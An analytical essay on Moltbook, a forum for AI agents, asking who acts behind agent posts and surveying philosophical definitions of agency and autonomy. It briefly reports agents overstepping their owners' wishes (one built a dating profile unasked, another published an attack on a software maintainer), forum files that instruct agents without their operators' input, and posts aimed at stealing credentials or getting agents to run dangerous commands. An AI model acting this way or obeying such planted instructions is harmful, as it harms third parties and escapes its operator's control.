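# Autonomous agent, posting script or human relay: criteria for telling who is acting and whose words they are

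## Three ways to run an account

An AI agent, in the everyday sense, is a language model connected to software that lets it open web pages, run commands, send messages and publish posts. Many online accounts are now described as AI agents, but they may be run in any of three ways. A model may be running the account with nobody watching, a simple program may be posting sentences that a person wrote in advance, or a person may be copying text out of a chatbot and pasting it in by hand. The post looks the same in each case, so readers can't tell from it alone who or what acted, or whose words they are reading. The problem is older than language models, but a website called Moltbook brought it to public attention in early 2026.

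### A forum for machines

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026, as a forum where only AI agents could post, comment and vote. It works much like Reddit, with threads on topic boards called submolts. Two days after the launch, the home page showed a count of 32,912 agents and a notice that humans were "welcome to observe" (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). Within days the count reached about 1.5 million. In the most widely shared posts, agents pondered their own consciousness or discussed a crustacean-themed religion. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

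Then the security company Wiz examined the site's database, which Schlicht's AI-written code had left open to anyone who found a key in the page source. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 each. Nothing limited how many accounts one owner could register. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes, and Neowin reports one researcher's remark that his own agent had registered 500,000. If that figure is right, a single agent registered a third of the total, and the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had.

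Wiz concluded that the network was largely people "operating fleets of bots". The ratio of accounts to owners doesn't establish this on its own, because one person can own 88 accounts and have a separate model run each one in its own loop. Most of the registered accounts also seem never to have posted. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) collected 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days, and they came from about 39,500 accounts.

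Wiz also found that Moltbook at first did not check what kind of sender was posting. The site receives posts through a programming interface, an address to which software sends commands, and anyone with an account's access key could publish by typing the command themselves. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reports that a *Wired* reporter posed as a bot with ChatGPT's help. While the database was open, a stranger could also take over any account or rewrite any post, and Wiz changed a post to prove it.

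Schlicht's team closed the hole on February 1 and later that month added a puzzle meant to keep humans out. In March Meta announced that it was buying the site for an undisclosed sum and that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, would join its Superintelligence Labs (Sobhan, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, 2026). Moltbook is still running. On October 1 it listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified human owner, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis in the Brazilian magazine Exame. The ten busiest accounts produced 52% of the posts in the magazine's sample from June to September, compared with 6% in the viral phase.

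### One post, three routes

Suppose the sentence "A backup nobody has tested is a rumour" appears on Moltbook. An agent loop, a posting script or a hand relay could have put it there.

An agent loop is software that repeatedly describes the current situation to a model, carries out the action the model chooses and feeds back the result. Most agents on Moltbook run this loop with OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. The operator, the person who sets up and runs the account, starts with a handful of text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, boundaries and tone, AGENTS.md its operating instructions, and MEMORY.md its long-term notes. OpenClaw copies the files' contents into the model's prompt at the start of each new session. These instructions may not stay as the operator left them, because the agent can edit and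 extend any of the files itself, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents* by Bau Lab, whose researchers at Northeastern University run several such agents.

A timer called the "heartbeat" starts the runs. By default, it sends the model a fixed message every 30 minutes (every hour under some Anthropic logins), with instructions to read a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. If nothing on the list needs doing, the model replies with a code word and the software discards the reply. The software skips the run if the checklist is empty, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and, according to OpenClaw's documentation, "the model decides what to do".

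An operator signs an agent up for Moltbook by sending it a link to an instruction file. The agent follows the instructions to register and receives an access key and a claim link. The operator then uses the link to claim the account by publishing a post on X. The same file, which Willison quotes, also tells the agent to add a recurring task to its checklist. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent should fetch a second file from Moltbook and follow that too. A later copy on ClawHub, a directory of such files, shortens the interval to 30 minutes. So part of what an agent does on the forum follows instructions from the forum's owner that neither the operator nor the model wrote.

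The timer fires at two o'clock, while the operator is at lunch. The model reads its checklist, finds that its last visit was at half past nine, and requests the forum's instructions, then the latest threads. OpenClaw fetches each in turn and returns the text. One thread is about a lost hard disk. The model responds with a command to publish the sentence about backups, a subject the operator has never thought about. OpenClaw sends it to Moltbook with the access key, and the forum's confirmation goes into the model's next prompt. The model records the time of the visit and stops.

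A posting script can work without a model. On Sunday the operator typed forty sentences into a file, including the one about backups, and wrote a short program that starts at two each day, sends the next line to Moltbook with the access key and crosses it off. If the sentence about backups is posted on a day when the top thread is about a lost hard disk, that's a coincidence, because the program reads nothing on the forum.

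In a hand relay, the model writes the text and a person does everything else. For example, the operator asks a chatbot for five short remarks about computing, picks one, and later posts it by pasting it into a command with the access key. The chatbot has no connection to Moltbook, and the conversation need not mention the forum.

Moltbook receives the same thing each time: a title, a text, the name of a board and a key.

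### Five questions to ask of a post

Asking whether "an AI posted it" runs several matters together. They come apart into five questions:

- Who set the aim? Usually a person wanted the account to exist and to post about something. It isn't always so simple: Bau Lab's agents include one, Flux, that started out from a conversation with another agent and not from a human's set-up.
- What started this run? It may have been a timer, another program or a person's command.
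- What chose the content? This means the topic and the point, as distinct from the sentence that expresses them.
- What produced the wording?
- Could a person stop it before release? Someone may have read the text and let it go, or may have had a chance to intervene only in theory.

| | Agent loop | Posting script | Hand relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim? | The operator, through standing instructions, and in part the forum's own file | The operator | The operator |
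| What started this run? | A timer | A timer | The operator |
| What chose the content? | The model, within its instructions | The operator, in advance | The operator, from what the model offered |
| What produced the wording? | The model | The operator | The model |
| Could a person stop it before release? | Only by watching, or by having set up an approval step | Yes, until the appointed hour | Yes; nothing goes out unless the operator sends it |

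The loop counts as a script if we classify it by what started the run, but as a relay if we classify it by where the wording came from. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a post and still disagree about whether a machine "really" posted it.

An operator has little time to stop an agent. When the operator sends a message in the middle of a run, OpenClaw passes it to the model before the next step and skips actions that haven't begun, but an action already under way continues. To hold back the sentence about backups, an operator would have to be watching and would have perhaps a few seconds to intervene.

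Real accounts also mix the arrangements. For example, every ten minutes a script might pick the newest thread, send a model a fixed request for a short, friendly comment on it, and post whatever comes back. The output looks like an agent's because the model writes new wording each time. But the script's rules determine when and where to post, and the model can't choose to read something else. Moltbook may have many accounts like this. Exame found 651 comments with apparent instructions or drafts left in by mistake, some opening with a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. However, a full agent loop could leave the same traces, and they don't show who wrote the instructions.

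The opposite mixture is an agent told exactly what to say. The operator sends an OpenClaw agent the sentence about backups and orders it to post the sentence word for word. The agent runs its whole loop, in which the model finds the right command, publishes the post and perhaps gets past an error, and the machine's logs would show an agent at work. Yet the operator set the aim, started the run, chose the content and wrote the words. If the order is only "post something about backups", the model chooses the wording, though the operator still chose the topic.

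People disagree about how far human direction of agents extends. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s verdict that even the bot-written posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". It also quotes the view of Cobus Greyling, of the software firm Kore.ai, that nothing happens on Moltbook without explicit human direction. Greyling's view fits the agent told what to say, but it fits a run that a timer starts while the operator is away only if a standing instruction counts as explicit direction for everything that follows from it.

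### People passing for machines

People posed as machines long before language models existed. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court in Vienna the Turk, a chess-playing figure with a human player hidden in its cabinet.

Researchers later turned this trick into an experimental method. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a volunteer uses what seems to be a working computer system while an unseen person supplies some or all of its answers. The design researcher Nigel Cross did this in the 1960s, with a person responding in place of a design computer. John F. Kelley named the method around 1980 at Johns Hopkins University, while developing a calendar program that could take typed English. In the early sessions Kelley wrote every response himself. He then replaced his interventions with code piece by piece, so the answers came partly from him and partly from the program, until it could run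 while he only observed.

From 2015 to 2018, Facebook tested M, an assistant inside its Messenger app that brought the same mixture of software and human work to ordinary users. Software handled some requests, and staff corrected its answers or did the task themselves. Facebook was open about employing them, but users could not tell how much of a given reply a person had written.

In these cases the hidden person supplied a skill that the machine lacked. A missing skill explains little on Moltbook, since any current model can write a passable forum post. A person who poses as an agent there gains an audience, and *The Verge* reported links between several prominent accounts and people with something to promote.

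### What depends on the answer

Researchers have used Moltbook as evidence about how AI systems behave in groups. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia 2026) treats the site as "exclusively populated by AI agents". Garcia and two colleagues analysed over 4 million posts from some 185,000 active accounts and found many patterns familiar from human communities, such as very uneven activity and attention that fades with time. They infer that crowds of agents share some structure with human society. But these patterns would also be expected if humans had done much of the posting. The relation between a post's votes and the size of its discussion differed from the human pattern, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Exame cites a study by Ning Li of Tsinghua University that traced none of the viral phenomena to a clearly autonomous account, which weakens the stronger claims about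 spontaneous machine culture.

Plain automation can also distort a sample. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that put out about 5,000 posts in one minute at their peak. The company's work depends less on who was behind the accounts, because it was looking for posts that try to steal credentials or get other agents to run dangerous commands, and those are harmful whether a model or a person wrote them.

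Responsibility depends on how the account is run. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore sites for agents, and said he later discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. He would clearly be responsible for the profile if he had pasted it in by hand, but with an agent running in a loop, his responsibility depends on what he told it to do and what he could have foreseen. The matter is more serious when the text harms someone else, as when the self-described agent "MJ Rathbun" published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer in February 2026 while its operator stayed in the background.

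How much readers trust a post depends on its source. An agent's warning about a faulty tool deserves some trust if the agent ran into the fault, and much less if the toolmaker's competitor typed it. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had made a given post. A few days earlier, Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, had gone further, telling Fortune there was "definitely no definition for an authentic AI". Better verification might one day tell people from programs, but it won't define an authentic AI.

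## What makes a system an agent

In everyday use, "agent" can mean someone who acts on another's behalf, as a travel agent does, or more broadly anyone who does anything. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) notes that the narrow sense depends on the wide one, since nobody can act in another's place without acting. So whether the thing behind an account is an agent depends first on what it takes to act rather than merely be moved. Philosophers and scientists have given several answers, which disagree about the three ways of getting a sentence about backups onto Moltbook.

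### Intentions, predictions and sensors

In *Agency* (1971), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an event is someone's action if there is at least one description under which the person did it intentionally. Suppose I mean to empty a cup of tea, but the cup turns out to hold coffee. I spill the coffee unintentionally, but the spill is still my action because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which I did intentionally. If you jog my arm and the coffee spills, there is no description under which I spilled it intentionally, so the spill is not my action.

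The operator of the posting script typed forty sentences on Sunday in order to publish them. When the script posts the line about backups on Thursday, the operator has published it, and the program has not acted. A person who pastes in a chatbot's remark also means to post it. The operator of the agent loop intentionally set up an account that would post but never thought of backups, so it is unclear whether anyone posted about them intentionally. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Inference* that, in Davidson's view, an intentional act must be caused by mental states such as beliefs and desires. On this view, the model acted only if it has such states.

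In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described a way to predict what a system will do: assume that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expect it to act rationally on them. If this works reliably, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense Dennett thought worth having. He was willing to try the method even on a thermostat, though we can predict a thermostat just as well from knowing how it works. The same is true of the posting script. Anyone who has seen the file knows that line 23 goes out tomorrow at two, and assuming that the program wants to educate people doesn't improve the prediction. With the agent loop, by contrast, nobody could work out from billions of numerical weights how the model will respond to a thread about a lost hard disk, but we can make a fair guess by assuming that it wants to be helpful and knows about backups.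 The method also helps predict what a relayed chat model will write, but not whether the remark will appear on the forum, because a person decides that.

To separate agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. Someone else may have designed the agenda. A thermostat qualifies, which they accepted as an oddity of an extreme case. A payroll program doesn't, because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. They thought a spell checker might well be an agent if it corrects words as the user types, but not if it waits for a command.

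The posting script resembles the payroll program, except that it crosses off each line it sends, so what it does today changes what it reads tomorrow. It is therefore arguably an agent if its environment is the text file, but not if its environment is Moltbook, which it never reads. Franklin and Graesser accept that whether a system is an agent can depend on its environment. In their example, a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark. The agent loop qualifies on the forum, but only if we count the timer, the files and the model as one system, because the model alone computes a reply when the software calls it and then stops. A chat model in a hand relay fails for a further reason, because it needs a person to feed it input and use its output, and an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense does not.

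Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set much stricter conditions in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must have individuality, meaning that it marks itself off from its surroundings by its own workings. It must be a source of activity in those surroundings, and it must regulate that activity by norms, so that things can go well or badly for it. Their model is the living cell, and even a very primitive cell can meet these conditions, because it falls apart if it fails to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. The conditions don't restrict agency to living things, but current software does poorly on them. An OpenClaw agent partly meets the activity condition because it begins runs on its own timer. It does poorly on individuality because the operator decided which files and programs make it up, and on norms because a month of bad posts doesn't affect its ability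 to keep running. The operator might switch it off over those posts, but that would be applying the operator's norm. A system that had to earn the money for its own server would come closer to meeting the conditions.

### If upvotes deleted posts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. Experimenters can test for this. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The posting script matched the thread about a lost hard disk by chance, just as the rock happened to fit the pipe.

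"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change, perhaps over repeated trials, goes left. The mouse is an agent because its choice depends on what that choice leads to.

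The same experiment works for a forum account. Suppose the operator wants useful advice to stay where readers can find it. A lively remark draws upvotes 80% of the time and a plain one 20% of the time. At first, upvoted posts stay on the front page and the rest sink, so lively remarks are the better choice. Then Moltbook changes its rule to delete every post that gets upvotes and keep the rest on the front page. A lively remark now has a 20% chance of staying visible, and a plain one has an 80% chance.

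The posting script sends the next line on its list each day regardless of the new rule. An agent loop that can observe the change can respond to it. It might read the forum's announcement, or find from its notes that its popular posts keep disappearing, and then write more plainly or ask readers not to vote. If nothing it reads reveals the change, it will carry on as before. The test concerns only changes the system is aware of, so this doesn't count as a failure. A chat model whose words a person relays will also carry on as before unless that person mentions the new rule when asking for remarks.

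A further experiment can show the agent's aims. Suppose Moltbook stops using votes to decide which posts stay visible. An agent that sought votes only for visibility will stop adjusting its posts to earn them. If it keeps doing so, votes are one of its aims, regardless of what the operator wrote in its file.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. If the operator notices that posts are being deleted and writes forty duller sentences for the script, the script and the operator together have adapted. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an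 agent.

A model with fixed weights complicates the test. Training adjusts the weights, but they normally don't change afterwards, however the world responds to the model's output. A system's policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a system trained by trial and error is generally not an agent once its policy is frozen. They treat the training process as the agent, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. By that reasoning, the model in the agent loop on Moltbook isn't an agent, even if it starts writing dull posts on the day it reads about the deletions. Its policy already included "write dull posts if upvotes delete them", and the announcement only triggered that part.

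That seems too strict for a system that reads its situation afresh at each step. We can also treat everything the model has read so far as part of its circumstances, and ask how it chooses posts before and after the announcement. On that description, its way of choosing has changed without any change to its weights. MEMORY.md supports this description, because the loop can build up notes over many visits, much as the mouse learns over many trials. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes, so the definition doesn't determine which description to use. A model's replies also vary from run to run, so one dull post is weak evidence, and an experimenter would have to compare many runs under each rule.

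Their procedure is also known to wrongly assign all of a person's and a robot's decisions to one agent when the two share a single aim. This matters for accounts with operators, because an operator and an OpenClaw agent may both want the same posts to succeed.

| | Posting script | Agent loop | Relayed chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No; the operator acts | Only if beliefs and desires of the model's own cause the post | The person posts; the model's writing is an act on the same condition as in the loop |
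| Dennett | No useful gain over knowing the program | Yes | Yes for the wording, no for the posting |
| Franklin and Graesser | Not on the forum | Yes, with timer and files included | No |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, unless we include the operator | Depends on whether reading counts as adapting | Only if someone reports the change, and then as for the loop |

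The philosopher Leonard Dung gives each system a profile rather than a single verdict on whether it is an agent. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, list the profile's five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (running without outside intervention), efficacy, planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A posting script runs without intervention and gets its posts onto the forum, but it does not plan or act for reasons. A relayed chat model may plan a remark and fit it to a purpose, but it can do nothing on the forum without the person who relays its words. The agent loop has all five properties to some degree, if we allow that it acts for reasons. Verdicts therefore differ with the definition used: the loop more readily counts as an agent than the chat model under definitions that stress contact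 with the world, while the two count about equally under definitions that stress reasons.

### A reply for every conversation

A programmer could get the posting script to pass the upvote experiment by adding a branch that sends a duller line next if a popular post disappears. The script would still fail at the next change nobody had foreseen. With a branch for every possible turn of events, it would resemble the machine Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

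Block's target was a view of intelligence inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.
2. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous.
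3. A very large team with plenty of time could in principle list every conversation in which one party talks sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
4. A simple machine could use the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's next remark it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, and it goes on like this for the hour.
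5. The machine therefore responds sensibly to whatever anyone says.
6. But it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all it does is search a list.
7. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The argument depends mainly on the sixth step. An obvious objection is that people designed every machine, so every machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, as children do whatever their parents contributed. If his list-searcher makes a clever pun, though, someone on the team thought of that pun for that exact conversation, and colleagues could credit that person with the cleverness. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once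 and copies each one's moves against the other, which lets him play brilliant chess without needing any talent for it.

Block also compares the machine to a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies too, but the person at the other end has to hear the questions. The machine's programmers did all their work beforehand and never see what the judge types. The operator of a posting script is in the same position as the programmers while the script runs.

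Block's conclusion is about intelligence, but if we agree that a machine that looks up its replies in a list isn't an agent, his argument also shows that behaviour alone can't separate an agent from a script. Someone who follows Dennett's method could disagree, and answer that anything so predictable from beliefs and desires is an agent, however it works inside. Block's machine matches an intelligent speaker both in what it says and in what it would have said to other questions. If it were told that upvotes now delete posts, it would reply with a sensible plan. So even experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues, if they looked only at responses, couldn't tell it from a thinking system that gives the same ones. We would have to look inside the machine or find out where it came from.

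### Whether such a machine could exist

The machine would need an absurdly large table. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour of conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of only 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. It proposes to measure intelligence by dividing the logarithm of the number of cases a system handles by the storage it uses. By that measure, the table scores practically zero. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) emphasizes that the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

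Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculated from the physical limits on storing and transmitting information that a memorizing machine could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds (*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, 2015).

Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition, and one conceivable exception refutes a definition. That seems right about definitions. But Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply, as McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, that Turing offered no definition and needed his test to work only in the actual world. The accounts on Moltbook are in the actual world too, where a long conversation full of unexpected turns is very good evidence against stored replies, even if it isn't a proof. Shieber (2006) recommends accepting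 this kind of statistical proof in place of a logical one. However, the same conversation does nothing to rule out a person at the keyboard.

Short exchanges are easier for a machine to fake. Block suggests that a simpler machine might combine a small stock of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. ELIZA picked out keywords, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" If it found no keyword, it could return to something the user had said earlier. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. People also get bored and miss the point, so a machine can give some poor answers and still do as well as a typical person. Forum comments are often only a sentence or two long, and a posting script with a few such tricks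 could write several that pass as a person's.

Dennett suggested amending the definition to count a system as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponentially growing search. Block points out that this concedes Block's conclusion, because it adds a condition on the system's internal processing. He also doubts that the condition is enough. A computer that predicted your typing by tracking every particle in your body would need no such search, and in his view it arguably wouldn't be thinking, though he admits he hasn't fully argued this.

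McDermott attacks the toaster comparison by asking how the table came about. Suppose that scientists write a program that models a human mind, and that we're willing to say it has beliefs. An automatic procedure, rather than a team of writers, could then convert it into a table of everything it would say in an hour, much as a programmer might store the results of a calculation to save time later. McDermott argues that the table is an optimised version of the original program and should get whatever mental states we grant the original. He thinks we're misled because we look at the trivial program that searches the table and ignore the table itself.

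Block says in a footnote that the machine's history doesn't matter: it would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. So he and McDermott agree that human writers aren't essential to the case, but they disagree about whether turning a mind into a table destroys it. I find this hard to settle for a table that nobody could build, but something similar often happens on a small scale. An operator can have a model write the forty sentences on Sunday and load them into the posting script. The script's code is the same as when the operator typed the sentences. Although a model has now worked them out, the script still can't answer a question about any of them on Thursday.

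*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument and holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, behaviour could distinguish the machine from an intelligent system.

If a language model were just a table of memorised text, as some people suspect, the agent loop would be a posting script with a very long file. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats Block's machine, often nicknamed Blockhead, as the classic form of this worry. A table fails outside its entries, so, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give you 13 × 12. Models do memorise some text, and they are trained on so much of it that it can be hard to know whether a question is new to them. But experimenters can look inside small models. *Does ChatGPT Have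 a Mind?* (2024) describes one trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we do with hours on a clock. It first memorised answers, then learned a general method for computing them, and then discarded what it had memorised.

### Beliefs, desires and consciousness

Inspecting a system's internals helps only if we know what to look for. According to Ranisch and Salloch, the standard philosophical definition of agency is the capacity to act intentionally, which philosophers usually explain in terms of mental states. Some critics think this definition suits machines poorly because their mental states are so hard to establish, and they prefer to judge agency by observable behaviour. Block's machine poses a problem for this approach, at least in theory, because it would seem to behave intelligently while only looking up stored responses.

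Wilson and colleagues want to keep mental states in the definition of agency. They draw on a 1995 distinction by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings between a weak notion of agency (running independently, communicating, reacting and taking the initiative) and a strong one that adds states such as belief, intention and emotion. AI researchers mostly kept the weak notion, but Wilson and colleagues think it leaves out too much. They require that a system act on beliefs and desires, that its acts follow rationally from them, and that an observer be able to trace the acts back to them.

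They then build such a system. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to hidden facts about its surroundings, and its desires are built-in preferences for some observations over others. In a simulated T-shaped maze, it can go left or right, towards cheese or a shock, or look at a cue first. An observer can inspect the probabilities and preferences behind each move. Nobody wrote such quantities into a language model, so even if SOUL.md reads like a list of desires, it would take further work to show that anything inside the model functions as a desire and causes the posts.

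The maze does not require the system to feel anything, so one can hold that agency needs beliefs and desires without holding that it needs consciousness. Someone who thinks a real desire has to be felt will say that Wilson and colleagues have modelled desires without producing any. Ranisch and Salloch note that the answer depends on basic assumptions that philosophers still dispute. If agency needs consciousness, the only Moltbook accounts we can be sure have an agent behind them are those run by people posing as AIs.

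Researchers who build and test these systems haven't agreed on a definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, reports that no definition is widely accepted. Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions in 1996 and also found no general agreement. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which arguably includes a posting script. Anthropic requires that a language model direct its own process and use of tools. That excludes the posting script, and also a program that prompts a model for a friendly comment every ten minutes and posts the result.

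Lassiter and Bent therefore sort the available tests under five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, use three: rigid preferences, independent operation, and persistence in pursuing goals. Both lists, like Dung's, include goals and some form of independence, but they don't all define independence the same way. The posting script is highly autonomous in Dung's sense, because it runs without intervention, but it can't operate independently in Boddy and Joseph's sense, which requires getting on with a task by making reasonable assumptions from context.

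## Whether an agent set up by a person acts on its own

"On its own" can mean that nobody is helping, or that nobody else set the goal. A child who tidies her bedroom alone because a parent told her to is acting on her own only in the first sense. People arguing about Moltbook often confuse the two, so they need separate names. Operational independence means running without a person's input or approval at each step. Autonomy of aims means acting on aims that are in some sense the system's own.

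The posting script acts independently but has no aims of its own. It publishes a line at two each day while its operator is abroad, but the operator wanted the lines published, and nothing in the program could give rise to a different aim. A novelist living under censorship, by contrast, can't publish independently, because an official has to approve every page before it is printed, but the book and her reasons for writing it are her own.

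WBUR (2026) contrasts OpenClaw, as an "agentic" system, with ChatGPT and other models that wait for a prompt. *Welcome to Moltbook*, by thezvi, quotes a commentator who went further and called the forum "basically proof" that AIs can have independent agency. A post that appears while the agent's operator is asleep is good evidence that nobody approved it, but it doesn't show whose purpose the post served.

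### What the autonomy scales measure

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without human help. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for the remote control of undersea equipment. Two scales from 2025 apply the idea to AI agents.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it run without its user, and they name each of their five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports when asked. At the highest, the agent delivers a finished report with data analysis and charts, and the user can only read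 its logs or press an emergency off switch. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes six levels, numbered zero to five, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | The user's role in Feng and colleagues | An example from Mirsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | A factory arm that repeats fixed movements even if the part is missing |
| 1 | Operator: runs the work and calls on the agent for help | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
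| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | A robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice while the agent leads | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Approver: clears obstacles and signs off on risky actions | A warehouse robot that supervisors can override |
| 5 | Observer: watches, and can only switch the agent off | A digital agronomist that manages planting and harvests without oversight |

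(Feng and colleagues' "operator" steers every step, unlike the operator of a Moltbook account, who may set it up and leave.)

Both scales measure operational independence. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a user's request starts the work even at Level 5, so the aim comes from outside at every level. Lassiter and Bent describe an older scale, by Morris and colleagues, on which autonomy rises as AI becomes more generally capable. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from ability. On their scale, a highly capable agent ranks low if it has to ask before each action, and an agent that can only use a calculator ranks high if it works unsupervised. To measure an agent's level, they would set it tasks without help, then increase the user's involvement one level at a time until it succeeds often enough. A posting script isn't an agent by their definition,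 because it contains no AI model, but it would pass this test without help.

Mirsky assumes that every system above Level 0 has a "persistent mission" and keeps to it, and discusses a system's aims only in connection with disobedience. A guide dog that refuses an order to walk in front of a car is still serving its mission of keeping the handler safe. Disobedience would mean rejecting the mission only at Level 5. A system could therefore rise from the bottom of the scale to the top without having an aim of its own.

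Agents don't always use the independence they have. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026, with free use of the command line and permission to rewrite their own instructions. The agents could have put a list of steps into their heartbeat checklists and worked through them unattended, but they almost never did. They kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, and so did Ash, an agent that had been told to act autonomously. The timers were faulty for part of the study, but the agents didn't take more initiative after the timers were repaired. Shapira and colleagues put the agents at Mirsky's Level 2, because they could handle email and files but did not reliably notice when a task was beyond them.

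### The puppetry argument

Moltbook's critics had more in mind than a lack of independence. In the *MIT Technology Review* article that Schneier on Security quotes, the case for puppetry is that people must create and verify the accounts and write the prompts that tell the bots how to behave, and that the agents do nothing they haven't been prompted to do. ArtReview draws the same conclusion from the finding that about 17,000 people were behind the agents. Written out in full, the argument is:

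1. A person supplied the aims and character of every agent on Moltbook.
2. Conduct whose aims and character come from someone else is that other person's conduct.
3. So whatever the agents did on Moltbook was really the conduct of people.

The first line is weaker than the word "prompted" makes it look. Every run of a language model starts from some text, so in that sense everything on Moltbook is prompted, but the text may be a timer's fixed message. A person can also prompt an agent by telling it what to say. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes a user who had a bot announce a plan to "overthrow humanity". It also quotes a software engineer who pointed out that owners can dictate posts, and added that an agent left to itself "just posts random AI slop". If so, that is a problem for the puppetry argument, since presumably no owner asked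 for those posts. The figure of 17,000 owners doesn't support the argument either, because it doesn't show what those owners told their agents.

Even if people did supply all of an agent's aims, the argument would still depend on the rule that an action belongs to whoever supplied the aim behind it. We don't accept that rule for human beings. If two parents raise their daughter to be honest, and at thirty she finds a wallet and hands it in, we credit her with returning it, even though her honesty came from them.

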